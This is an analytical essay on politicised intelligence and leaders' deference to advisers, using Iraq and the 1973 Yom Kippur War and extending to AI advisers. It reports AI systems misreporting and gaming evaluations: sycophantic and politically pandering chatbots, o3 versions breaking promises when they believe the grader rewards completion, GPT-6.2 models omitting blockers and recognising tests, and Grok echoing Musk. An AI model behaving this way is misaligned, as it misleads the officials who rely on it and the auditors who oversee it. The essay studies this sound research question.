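Rovner expects politicisation to do three kinds of damage. Estimates become more certain than the evidence allows. Agencies become slow to revise them, especially after publication, when a revision would mean publicly admitting error. Leaders and agencies also distrust each other for years, so leaders fall back on instinct.

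Advisers can also distort intelligence on their own initiative. From 1965 to 1970, CIA economists insisted that North Vietnam was not shipping arms through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville, despite growing evidence that it was. They conceded when Cambodian officers who had overthrown the country's ruler produced proof. A CIA historian later interviewed surviving participants and found that some had believed the US military wanted to expand the war into Cambodia and were determined not to give it an excuse. Warner thinks nobody knows how common such cases are, partly because the leaders who complain about them have interests of their own.

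A dispute in 2025 shows how hard it can be to tell the two directions apart. The Trump administration wanted to deport people under the Alien Enemies Act and needed a finding that Venezuela's government was directing an invasion of the United States. Pielke's *The Politicization of Intelligence* recounts that the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint estimates, did not supply one. In May the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, removed the council's acting chair. Critics called this punishment for an unwelcome judgement, while her office said she was ending politicisation.

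### The dispute over the Iraq analysts

Neither the US Senate Intelligence Committee nor the WMD Commission found that officials had made analysts change their judgements about Iraq's weapons. The Committee did not find that Vice President Dick Cheney had done so when he visited CIA headquarters and questioned analysts. But the Commission said that the analysts' working environment did not encourage scepticism.

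Three Democrats on the Senate committee disagreed with its emphasis. They pointed out that the CIA's ombudsman for politicisation, whose job was to hear analysts' complaints, had called the "hammering" on Iraq harder than any he had seen in 32 years at the agency.

On Rovner's account, officials could have influenced analysts without giving an order. He thinks they tolerated disagreement until mid-2002 and then began asking the same questions again and again, so analysts could tell what answer the officials hoped for. Vincent Cannistraro, a former CIA official, said that ambitious analysts who keep hearing "What about this?" start to focus on "what your political masters want to hear".

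Rovner has some evidence of a change. No earlier estimate had put Iraq's chemical stocks above 100 tons, but the October one gave a range of 100 to 500. The agencies had no new information and based the higher figure on what Iraq had held before the 1991 Gulf War. Tenet later admitted that papers for policymakers had been less cautious than internal ones. Rovner also reports that Iraq's foreign minister, a source for the French, had said through intermediaries that Iraq had no mobile germ factories. When a CIA officer asked for a meeting about him, headquarters refused, and someone told the officer, "It's about regime change."

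But some of the analysts' certainty came too early for this explanation. The CIA had reached its view of the aluminium tubes more than a year before the summer of 2002, and analysts had become confident about germ weapons by October 2001. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had weapons. Officials pressed the CIA hardest for proof that Saddam Hussein was working with al-Qaeda, and the agency largely resisted that pressure.

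The inquiries and their critics may both be right, because they were looking for different things. An analyst who never drops a judgement under pressure can still choose which reports to follow up and which caveats to keep with the president's wishes in mind, and may sincerely deny having been influenced. The critics' theory is therefore hard to test, since almost any overconfident estimate would fit it. The evidence that pressure had an effect is strongest for the wording of the estimate and the failure to revisit it after inspectors returned, and much weaker for the underlying belief that Iraq had weapons.

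### Why advisers agree with leaders who want the truth

The economist Canice Prendergast showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) that a leader can end up with subordinates who tell her what she already thinks, even if she wants the truth. In his model, a manager pays a worker to investigate something. She can't see how hard he worked, and she doesn't find out the truth in time to judge his report, so she compares it with what she has found herself. A careful investigator will match her findings more often than a lazy one, but a worker who can guess what she thinks can match it without investigating.

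A simple example shows how little the analyst needs to know. Suppose a site is equally likely to hold weapons or not. The leader's opinion is right 60% of the time, and the analyst's evidence is right 70% of the time. She doesn't tell him her opinion, but she rewards him when his report agrees with it.

If he has no idea what she thinks, he should report his evidence honestly. His report will match her opinion 54% of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4), compared with 46% if he reports the opposite. She can then rely on him and be right 70% of the time. Suppose instead that he gets a hint about her opinion, from a speech or from the questions she keeps asking. If the hint is right more than 54% of the time, he will match her opinion more often by following it than by reporting his evidence. His report then only echoes her own view, and she is back to being right 60% of the time.

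This gives some support to the critics on Iraq, because repeated questioning would be a much stronger hint of the leader's opinion than the analyst in this example needs. If the leader stopped rewarding agreement, the analyst would have no reason to lie, but he would also have no reason to investigate, because she has no other way to reward good work. She does better to hide her opinion, though this is difficult for a president who gives speeches.

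### A slant that the user cannot subtract

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) studies an AI adviser that knows more than its user and whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels. The adviser therefore tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users who don't expect this mistake the tilt for information, and their politics begin to distort their beliefs about facts. Even those who expect the tilt, and can correct for the predictable part, learn less because the AI's messages vary less with the truth.

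Suppose a site's threat level is either 20 or 80 out of 100, with equal odds, and a minister wants it to be 80 because she favours a strike. The adviser describes the threat in prose, which she translates into a number with a typical error of 20 points. She knows the adviser's habits exactly and picks whichever level better fits its words.

| Adviser's habit | How it describes a 20 | How it describes an 80 | How often the minister misjudges the site |
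|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 20 | 80 | 7% |
| Adds 15 to everything | 35 | 95 | 7% |
| Shades only the unwelcome answer | 60 | 80 | 31% |

The constant exaggeration does her no harm, but the third adviser makes harmless and dangerous sites sound alike, and she cannot recover the difference by correcting its advice.

Egorov and Sonin also find that well-informed people receive more informative and less slanted advice, so the users who most need help get the worst advice. Slant matters most when a person's political preferences diverge from her beliefs and less when they match, which departs from the usual worry about echo chambers. If a minister wants a strike but privately doubts that the site holds weapons, for example, flattering advice could remove the doubt that was holding her back.

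### How training for approval produces sycophancy

An AI adviser can behave like this without caring about anyone's feelings. Developers commonly show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Like Prendergast's manager, the rater often cannot check the facts. A user who states her opinion in the prompt also gives the chatbot a far better hint than Prendergast's worker gets.

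Even a slight preference for agreeable answers affects what the chatbot learns. In the standard version of this method, the difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If raters choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time when the answers are otherwise equally good, agreement raises an answer's score by about 0.2 (the logarithm of 0.55/0.45). A blunt answer has to be better by more than that in other ways to score higher. Training repeats this comparison over a huge number of answers, which teaches the chatbot to agree.

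Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. The company later said that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signals that kept sycophancy in check.

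Cheng and her colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models for sycophancy and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, including when the users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, those who talked to a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more.

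Politics produces a similar pattern. In *AI Pandering*, researchers had ChatGPT talk with invented users of different political views, and repeated the main analysis with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The chatbot pandered most to users with extreme views. It began early in the conversation and sometimes went on to encourage real-world action in line with those views.

#### An experiment in which choices moved the other way

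One fear is that such advisers push people further in the direction they already lean. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with 1,500 people and 30 decisions, from dividing an investment portfolio to supporting a public policy. Each participant faced ten of the decisions and first said which way they were leaning. Some then chose without help, some after chatting with an ordinary AI model, and some after chatting with a version instructed to be more sycophantic.

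The ordinary model was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who had started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chat. On questions with a correct answer, their accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers about the experiment, and 82% had predicted that the advice would drive people apart.

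The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but it did not drive them apart. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable, which seems to conflict with Cheng's result. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that today's models may already flatter about as much as users like. They sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found that their ordinary model was about as sycophantic as the average. They found no upward trend in sycophancy over time.

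They attribute this to people extracting the facts from the advice and discounting the flattery they expect. Such predictable flattery corresponds to the adviser in the table above who adds 15 to everything, whereas Egorov and Sonin's theory concerns the one who shades only unwelcome answers. The experiment suggests that ordinary models still pass on enough unwelcome information to be worth consulting, at least for members of the public making unfamiliar choices. A minister, by contrast, has usually defended her position in public, and her staff know what it is. She may also ask for help with a speech or a legal text that already assumes the policy is right, so arguments against it may never come up.

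### Models that work out what the grader wants

Flattery is a response to the user. But in training, a model's score comes from a grader, often an automated program, and the model could learn to aim for whatever the grader rewards. This is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards good work, such a model behaves identically to one that aims to do the job properly.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate the two. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. In the documents for one copy, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and in those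 for the other copy these preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

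The later version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so a test under those conditions would have made it look like the better adviser. The gap between the two columns shows that its honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, and that this dependence grew during training.

These versions had not gone through the safety training that publicly used models receive, and a promise about code differs from a briefing on a foreign army. But the finding makes Prendergast's worker a more realistic picture of an AI adviser than it first appears. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor of a model in everyday use as a kind of grader. If an agency scores its system's briefings by whether senior officials accept them, a model of this type would have an incentive to learn what those officials accept.

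In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. They performed about as well as their predecessor on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, according to the company's summary, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). In two tests, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked them, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists this behaviour under "Blocker Deception". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* explains that extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce it.

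The tests do not show why the models do this. The models may be trying to please a grader, because a report of finished work tends to score better than a report of a problem. For someone who takes advice, the effect may matter more than the cause. If a model cannot open one of three intelligence files and summarises the other two without saying so, its briefing is more confident than the evidence supports.

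### Owners, vendors and governments

The company that runs an AI adviser can shape its advice, as well as its users. The company writes the system's standing instructions, which users normally don't see, and adding one sentence to them is enough to change the system's politics. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), researchers had a model advise people dividing extra city money between public safety, veterans' services, schools and welfare. For the liberal version, they added an instruction to favour more money for schools and welfare. People who worked with a slanted model moved towards its position, including people from the opposite party.

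Several real examples involve Grok, xAI's chatbot. In February 2025 users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or President Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI blamed an employee who had added it without approval. In May Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects. xAI said somebody had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and it started to publish the instructions.

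In July users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before it answered a question on a controversial subject. According to xAI, nobody had told it to. When someone asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that it had none and looked up what xAI or Musk had said so that its answer would match. This closely resembles Rovner's indirect politicisation, in which subordinates work out the boss's view for themselves. xAI changed the model's instructions.

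Governments can impose a political line on AI models by law. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values". *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* is sceptical that AI can change public opinion on a large scale, but it counts state control over AI development among the larger dangers, because a regime can build its preferred story into the technology. An official in such a country who asks a domestic model about a protest movement may get the government's own position presented as independent analysis.

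Democracies have more influence as customers. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Vendors can meet part of this requirement by disclosing their models' instructions and test results. A neutrality rule could protect officials from a vendor's politics, and disclosure would help anyone check whether a model is neutral. But the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology it is meant to exclude, so vendors know which conclusions the administration dislikes. A company that wants a contract and isn't sure how an agency will judge neutrality has a reason to favour the administration's views.

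A model's political advice can be slanted without anyone having steered it. In the last week of Japan's general election campaign in February 2026, researchers described voters to five models from three companies and asked which party each voter should support. The models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views. According to Stanford FSI, the researchers traced this to the information the models could find and read, and no company appears to have intended it.

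### Asking the same question under different wishes

A human analyst who contradicts the president may lose a promotion or a job. An AI model has no livelihood to protect, so an agency can tell it to argue against the minister without worrying that it will hold back out of self-interest. In 2004 the National Intelligence Council repeatedly told the Bush administration that the insurgency in Iraq was growing and that the American occupation was the cause. Robert Hutchings, who chaired the council, recalled that nobody on the policy side wanted to consider this, according to Pielke. An AI system could deliver such a message every morning without risk to itself, but policymakers could still ignore it.

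The company behind the model has something to lose, and training can pass its interests on to the model. So the absence of a career removes only one cause of politicisation. The reply's stronger point is that people can measure a model's slant directly. Nobody can rerun 2002 with the same analysts and a president who opposed the war, but an auditor can give a model the same evidence, change only what the user says she wants, and compare the answers.

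Egorov and Sonin show that such a test works best if the auditor varies the user's preferences and beliefs separately. For the suspected weapons site, the auditor needs four versions of one request, in which the official either favours or opposes a strike and either expects or does not expect the site to hold weapons. If the files and her stated expectations stay the same, but the model puts the probability of weapons at 0.6 when she favours a strike and 0.4 when she opposes it, her wishes account for the difference. By comparing all four answers, the auditor can also estimate how strongly the model's advice responds to the facts, even though nobody can change what is in the building.

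The method works well for a probability, but it may miss the slant in a briefing that gives the right number and leaves out an informant's history. The auditor needs the system exactly as the official uses it, including the vendor's hidden instructions and any stored record of earlier conversations, because a model that has worked with a minister for a year can tailor its advice to her preferences without her stating them. A model may also recognise the test. OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, according to the summary that Mowshowitz reproduces. A model that aims its answers at the auditor may give all four imaginary officials the same careful answer but still flatter the real one.

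## Deference: when decision makers stop checking

Slanted or mistaken advice does the most damage when the recipient doesn't check it. Deference means accepting an adviser's judgement without testing it. It is often sensible, because nobody has time to test everything and a good adviser is usually right. But a leader who defers has no protection when the adviser is wrong about something important, as Israel's government discovered in 1973.

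### Israel in October 1973

At about 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Most of Israel's soldiers were reservists, so the country needed enough warning to call them up. At about 4:30 that morning, military intelligence warned of an attack, which it expected at 6 p.m. Israel recovered and won the war, but 2,656 Israelis died.

The Agranat Commission (1974), led by Israel's chief justice, placed most of the blame on military intelligence. It found that intelligence officers had clung to what they called "the conception", the theory that Egypt would not attack until it had the air power to strike Israel's main airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. The theory had once rested on good information, but in 1972 the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, decided to fight a limited war with the weapons he had. When Egypt and Syria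 massed unprecedented numbers of troops on the borders, analysts explained the Egyptian build-up as an exercise and the Syrian one as defensive. On 5 October they still rated the probability of war as "low".

Nobody else in the government had the job of correcting them. Only military intelligence evaluated the incoming reports, so the chief of staff, the defence minister, the prime minister and the cabinet all received the same assessment. Zvi Zamir, who led the foreign intelligence agency Mossad, testified that his agency's material pointed to a coming war, but that it "was not a forum for assessments". According to Ginsburg's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*, the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, said he had never heard an estimate that disputed the one from the head of military intelligence.

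Before the 1973 Yom Kippur War, the head of Israeli military intelligence, Eli Zeira, promised the army that he would always give enough warning for an orderly call-up of reserves. The army relied on this so completely that it made no detailed plan for its regular forces to hold both the Egyptian and Syrian fronts alone. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failures leading up to the war, found no grounds for such a promise.

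Zeira's record made him easy to believe. Egypt had massed troops in 1971, 1972 and May 1973 without attacking. A warning in May had led Israel to call up some reserves, and Defense News' *40 Years Later* recounts that this false alarm later helped sceptics dismiss more precise warnings. But an adviser who always predicts peace is right until a war starts, so Zeira's record was poor evidence that he could recognise preparations for a real attack.

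#### The listening devices

Israel had secret listening devices in Egypt, known as the "special means". Colonel Menachem Digli told the commission that he had asked Zeira to switch them on two or three times a day in the week before the war. Zeira refused until the night before the attack. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2014), Dayan and the chief of staff, David Elazar, believed the devices were on and had picked up nothing useful. Historians still ask whether Zeira misled them on purpose, and Raz re-examines the question in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*.

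The misunderstanding mattered because silence from a working device should lower the estimate of danger, as should an empty search for germ laboratories in Iraq, while silence from a device that is off is not evidence either way. Suppose a minister thinks war is 30% likely and that the devices would pick up signs of it 80% of the time if it were coming. He should lower his estimate to about 8% if the devices are on and silent, but leave it at 30% if they are off.

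#### Whether the ministers really deferred

The commission recommended removing Elazar, Zeira and several other officers, but it cleared Dayan. It found that, by the standard of reasonable conduct, he "was not obliged to order additional or different precautionary measures" beyond those his generals had recommended. It praised the prime minister, Golda Meir, for quickly ordering a full call-up on the morning of the attack. She resigned soon after the report appeared.

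The journalist Oren (2022), in *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*, thinks that the commission protected the politicians by portraying them as wholly dependent on military intelligence. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan told Meir directly that the Syrian army was in position to attack. Oren argues that she and Dayan made their own mistake by thinking that a call-up would do more harm than waiting, especially just before an election, and by being confident that the army could easily repel an invasion. Zeira later claimed that Dayan had known war was very likely, though Zeira had as much reason to shift the blame as Dayan did.

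If Oren is right, a second opinion might have changed little. His account also suggests that the ministers asked so few questions because they didn't want to call up the reserves, and so had little reason to challenge an adviser who said they needn't. The verdict on Dayan set a bad example because it showed later ministers that they could avoid blame by following official advice.

The commission wanted Mossad and the foreign ministry to produce assessments too, and the prime minister to have an intelligence adviser. *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (Roll, 2025) finds that most of these reforms failed to last because military intelligence resisted them and politicians took little interest. By 2023 more than one agency was assessing Gaza, but the agencies and the country's political leaders mistakenly believed that Israel had deterred Hamas from attacking.

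### The part of a decision that analysts can't make

After the Iraq war, the American WMD Commission opened its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) with a letter telling President Bush that policymakers should accept no important assessment "without sharp questioning". Analysts, the letter said, should have to explain how they reached a judgement, what they didn't know and what else might be true. In Britain, the Chilcot inquiry concluded that a group of ministers should have met at several points before the invasion to discuss the policy, partly to probe and challenge proposals (*2016 Chilcot Iraq War Report Extracts*).

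On this view, a leader who lets analysts do her thinking fails at her own job, because an estimate isn't enough to settle what she should do. Suppose an intelligence chief tells a prime minister that war is 10% likely, and that a call-up of reserves would prevent most of the harm from a surprise attack. She should order it if the harm it would prevent is more than ten times as bad as a needless call-up. The chief can supply the 10%, but he has no special knowledge of how to weigh a lost battle against a disrupted economy. If she hears "low probability" and moves on, she has let him make that comparison for her. The Agranat Commission thought that Elazar should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of the week before the war, using the information he already had.

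Questioning helps less if leaders question only what they dislike. Pfiffner concludes that senior Bush officials accepted intelligence about Iraq uncritically when it suited their policy and challenged it when it didn't. Suppose an agency sends a leader 50 reports that a threat exists and 50 that one doesn't, and 10 of each are wrong. If she questions only the reassuring reports and finds half of their errors, she is left with 10 false alarms and 5 missed threats. She has fewer errors, but most of them now support the case for war. She would do better to question both kinds of report in the same way.

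### What people do when a machine is wrong

Researchers divide automation bias into errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which they act on bad advice. Israel's leaders made an error of omission with a human adviser. Most of the recent experiments test errors of commission, which are easier to set up.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was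 right.

When the AI system gave wrong advice on the easier images, which participants could check against a guide, the cadets followed it 8% of the time and the public 18%. These figures adjust for differences such as age, knowledge of AI and skill at the task. The adjustment for skill matters because the cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than guessing. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't show this, because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets were all at one American academy.

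The cadets changed their answers about as often for a human as for an AI system. What they were told about testing mattered more. They switched 8.5% of the time when told that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing" and 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-placed trust, but in the experiment the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other, so the label alone was enough to raise deference.

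Doctors make similar mistakes. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice led them to change their minds about whether the figure was above 25%. They corrected a mistake 29 times and abandoned a right answer 38 times. The study reports automation bias of about 7%, which is 38 divided by all 560 assessments. That total includes assessments in which the advice was right, so the experts must have yielded to wrong advice at a rate higher than 7%.

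*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made their decisions less accurate than they were with no advice. In a randomised trial cited in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, doctors who used an advanced language model also tended to follow it when it was wrong.

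#### Earlier experiments

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Images rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Images rated correctly when it was wrong |
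|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the experts misread most of the images when the suggestion was wrong. The figures probably overstate the harm from bad advice, because good suggestions may have raised the middle-column scores above what the radiologists would have achieved alone. Radiologists in a real clinic would also soon stop trusting a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

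Horowitz and Kahn ran the original aircraft experiment on 9,000 adults and published it in 2024. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most experienced.

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict whether defendants would miss their trial or be arrested again. People who saw an algorithm's risk score did better than people who didn't, but worse than the score alone. They were also poor at judging how accurate the algorithm was, which they needed to know to decide when to overrule it.

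Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found a similar pattern when they combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). People with AI help usually did better than people without it, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. The pair tended to beat the human alone when the human was better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A human reviewer may therefore add the least accuracy where AI is most capable, but may still be needed to take responsibility or to notice an unusual case.

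### People who refuse good advice

Besides deferring too much, people also reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues mention the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the information.

In the aircraft experiment, Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. But the 45% seems to include everyone who kept their answer when the advice was correct, even if their answer already matched it. Only about half of the trials had correct advice, so if these were all real rejections, people would have rejected nearly all the correct advice they got. The experiment is therefore better evidence about following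 bad advice than about refusing good advice.

Judges in Kentucky provide clearer evidence that people can ignore a machine's advice for years. Since 2011, the state has required them to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that judges changed how they set bail at first but gradually returned to their old habits. They clearly still made the decisions themselves, though not necessarily well.

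Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use software that scores each child's risk to help them decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had spoken to the callers and could look up a family's records, so they had evidence that didn't come from the score. A president who reads only an AI system's briefing has no such evidence to check it against.

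A recent trial also found little sign of blind copying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot that helped prepare patients' cases for specialists. A computer did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but doctors could still have deferred to the chatbot in a few difficult cases, since that would barely change the average note.

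The setting seems to explain part of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews studies of AI that explains its advice, and counts nine that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks quickly. All four that didn't find it used experts doing work like their own. In the studies where such experts did show the bias, the evidence was much weaker. Experiments on the public therefore probably overstate how often a specialist will defer. But ministers are rarely specialists and often have to decide questions that are new to them.

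### Why people stop checking

People check AI advice less when checking is hard. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. The review that describes the simulation with 223 health professionals also reports that people defer more as advice becomes harder to verify. A minister can check a date in a briefing within a minute, but checking a judgement about a foreign leader's intentions may take a week and a second team of analysts.

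Time pressure made the experts' final estimates less accurate in *Stuck on Suggestions*, but they abandoned right answers for wrong ones about 7% of the time with or without it. A heavy workload also creates time pressure, because each additional recommendation leaves less time for the others.

A good track record makes people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more of these errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. It is partly reasonable to be less watchful when errors are rare. If each check takes ten minutes and a fifth of the recommendations are wrong, a reviewer finds an error about every 50 minutes. If only one in 500 is wrong, she has to check for about 83 hours to find one. Few people stay alert for that long, and few employers would pay for that much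 checking.

Fear of blame can lead people to follow a system's advice or to override it. Officials who follow bad advice can point to the system, but those who override good advice have to defend the decision alone. People also tend to blame harmful action more than harmful inaction, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite. An officer may therefore hesitate to order an attack that a machine recommends, but may also hesitate to stop a planned attack that will go ahead unless someone intervenes.

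#### Managers and executives

A survey from August 2026 suggests that executives are more likely than other workers to trust AI over their own judgement. The research company Charter questioned 5,002 American office workers who use AI in their jobs, and Peck (2026) reports the results in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*.

| Group | Number surveyed | Trust AI more than their own judgement |
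|---|---|---|
| Executives | 503 | 32.8% |
| Managers | 1,547 | 34.8% |
| Other employees | 2,952 | 16.3% |

Managers and executives both gave this answer about twice as often as other employees, and the difference between the two groups could be chance. Executives were also more than twice as likely as other workers to trust AI over a knowledgeable colleague. Among executives, 81% said they always or usually fact-check what AI tells them, compared with 71% of workers. Yet executives were 3.3 times as likely as workers to use answers they doubted (Batchelder, 2026, *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*).

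Brian Elliott, who helped lead the survey, thinks executives are less afraid than their staff of losing their jobs over a mistake. He also says executives mostly need summaries and general answers, which AI does well, while their staff work on details, where its faults show. If he is right about where the faults show, the people most likely to notice an error are often not the ones who make the decision.

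The survey measured what people said about their trust in AI, and they may behave differently when a decision matters. Some may also be right to trust AI over themselves, if it has more information about the question. The respondents were company executives rather than heads of government, but Elliott's explanation could also apply to ministers, who rely on summaries too and have to sound sure about subjects they barely know.

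### Skills that fade without practice

A reviewer can be willing to check AI's work but no longer know how. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people keep the skills they need for oversight by doing the work, and that AI now does that work for them. In its example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them may gradually lose her sense of when a clause was left out on purpose. The article presents this as an argument and doesn't measure any loss of skill.

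Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied examinations that doctors carried out without AI at four centres in Poland, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain some of the fall. But the doctors were experienced, and the change appeared within months.

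Intelligence analysts could lose skills in the same way. An analyst who has read raw reports for ten years may notice that a source has changed his story. If her successor has read only AI summaries, he may miss the change and approve the report. He will also have trouble noticing the decline in skill, because he has no earlier performance of his own to compare with. Airlines deal with this problem by making pilots practise flying by hand, and an agency could have its analysts write some assessments without AI, although the work would be slower.

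### A thousand recommendations

A simple calculation shows how these pressures combine. Suppose an office receives 1,000 AI recommendations a month, of which 2% are wrong, and its reviewers catch half of the errors. The office then buys more software and receives twice as many recommendations, with the same error rate. The same reviewers now have half as long for each one. If they catch only a quarter of the errors as a result, the number they miss rises from 10 to 30 a month.

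| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 40 |
| Errors caught | 10 | 10 |
| Errors that pass | 10 | 30 |

The volume has doubled, but the number of errors that pass has tripled. A manager who counts only the errors that reviewers catch would still see ten each month and conclude that nothing had changed. To keep the number of errors that pass at ten a month, the developer would have to cut the system's error rate from 2% to about 0.7%.

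Reviewers can also create errors by rejecting good advice. Of the original 1,000 recommendations, 980 are correct. If the reviewers wrongly reject just over 1% of those, they add as many mistakes as they remove. Whether review still helps the office depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Wrongly rejecting a recommended air strike may delay it by a day while someone looks again, but wrongly approving one may kill the people in a harmless building. An office that approves loans might reasonably decide that reviewing every recommendation isn't worth the time.

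## When many advisers share one source

A leader who can't check advice herself can ask more advisers. If they agree, she will usually feel more confident, which is reasonable if they reached their views independently. But advisers who share data, premises or training can all make the same mistake.

Suppose a minister thinks there is a 50% chance that a site holds weapons, and that three intelligence services are each right 80% of the time. If they investigate separately and all report weapons, she should be 98% sure. If only one investigates and the other two repeat its report, she should be 80% sure, as if she had asked one service.

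### What foreign services knew about Iraq

Before the 2003 war, the American, British, Israeli, German and French intelligence services all believed that Iraq had banned weapons. Germany's agreement persuaded some doubters because its government opposed the war, but a politically independent service can still lack evidence of its own.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), the intelligence services shared the assumption that any weapons Iraq could not prove it had destroyed still existed. They also read each other's assessments. A committee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, described a "vicious circle" in which an Israeli assessment could shape a foreign service's view and return to Israel as apparent confirmation. The newspaper Business Recorder reported that French President Jacques Chirac, whose own services believed Iraq had the weapons, told the UN's chief inspector, Hans Blix,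 that intelligence services sometimes "intoxicate each other".

Israel had found no clear sign of the weapons through its own spying, though it could not rule them out. Yet its military intelligence raised its estimate of Iraq's long-range missiles from several to tens, and finally to between 50 and 100.

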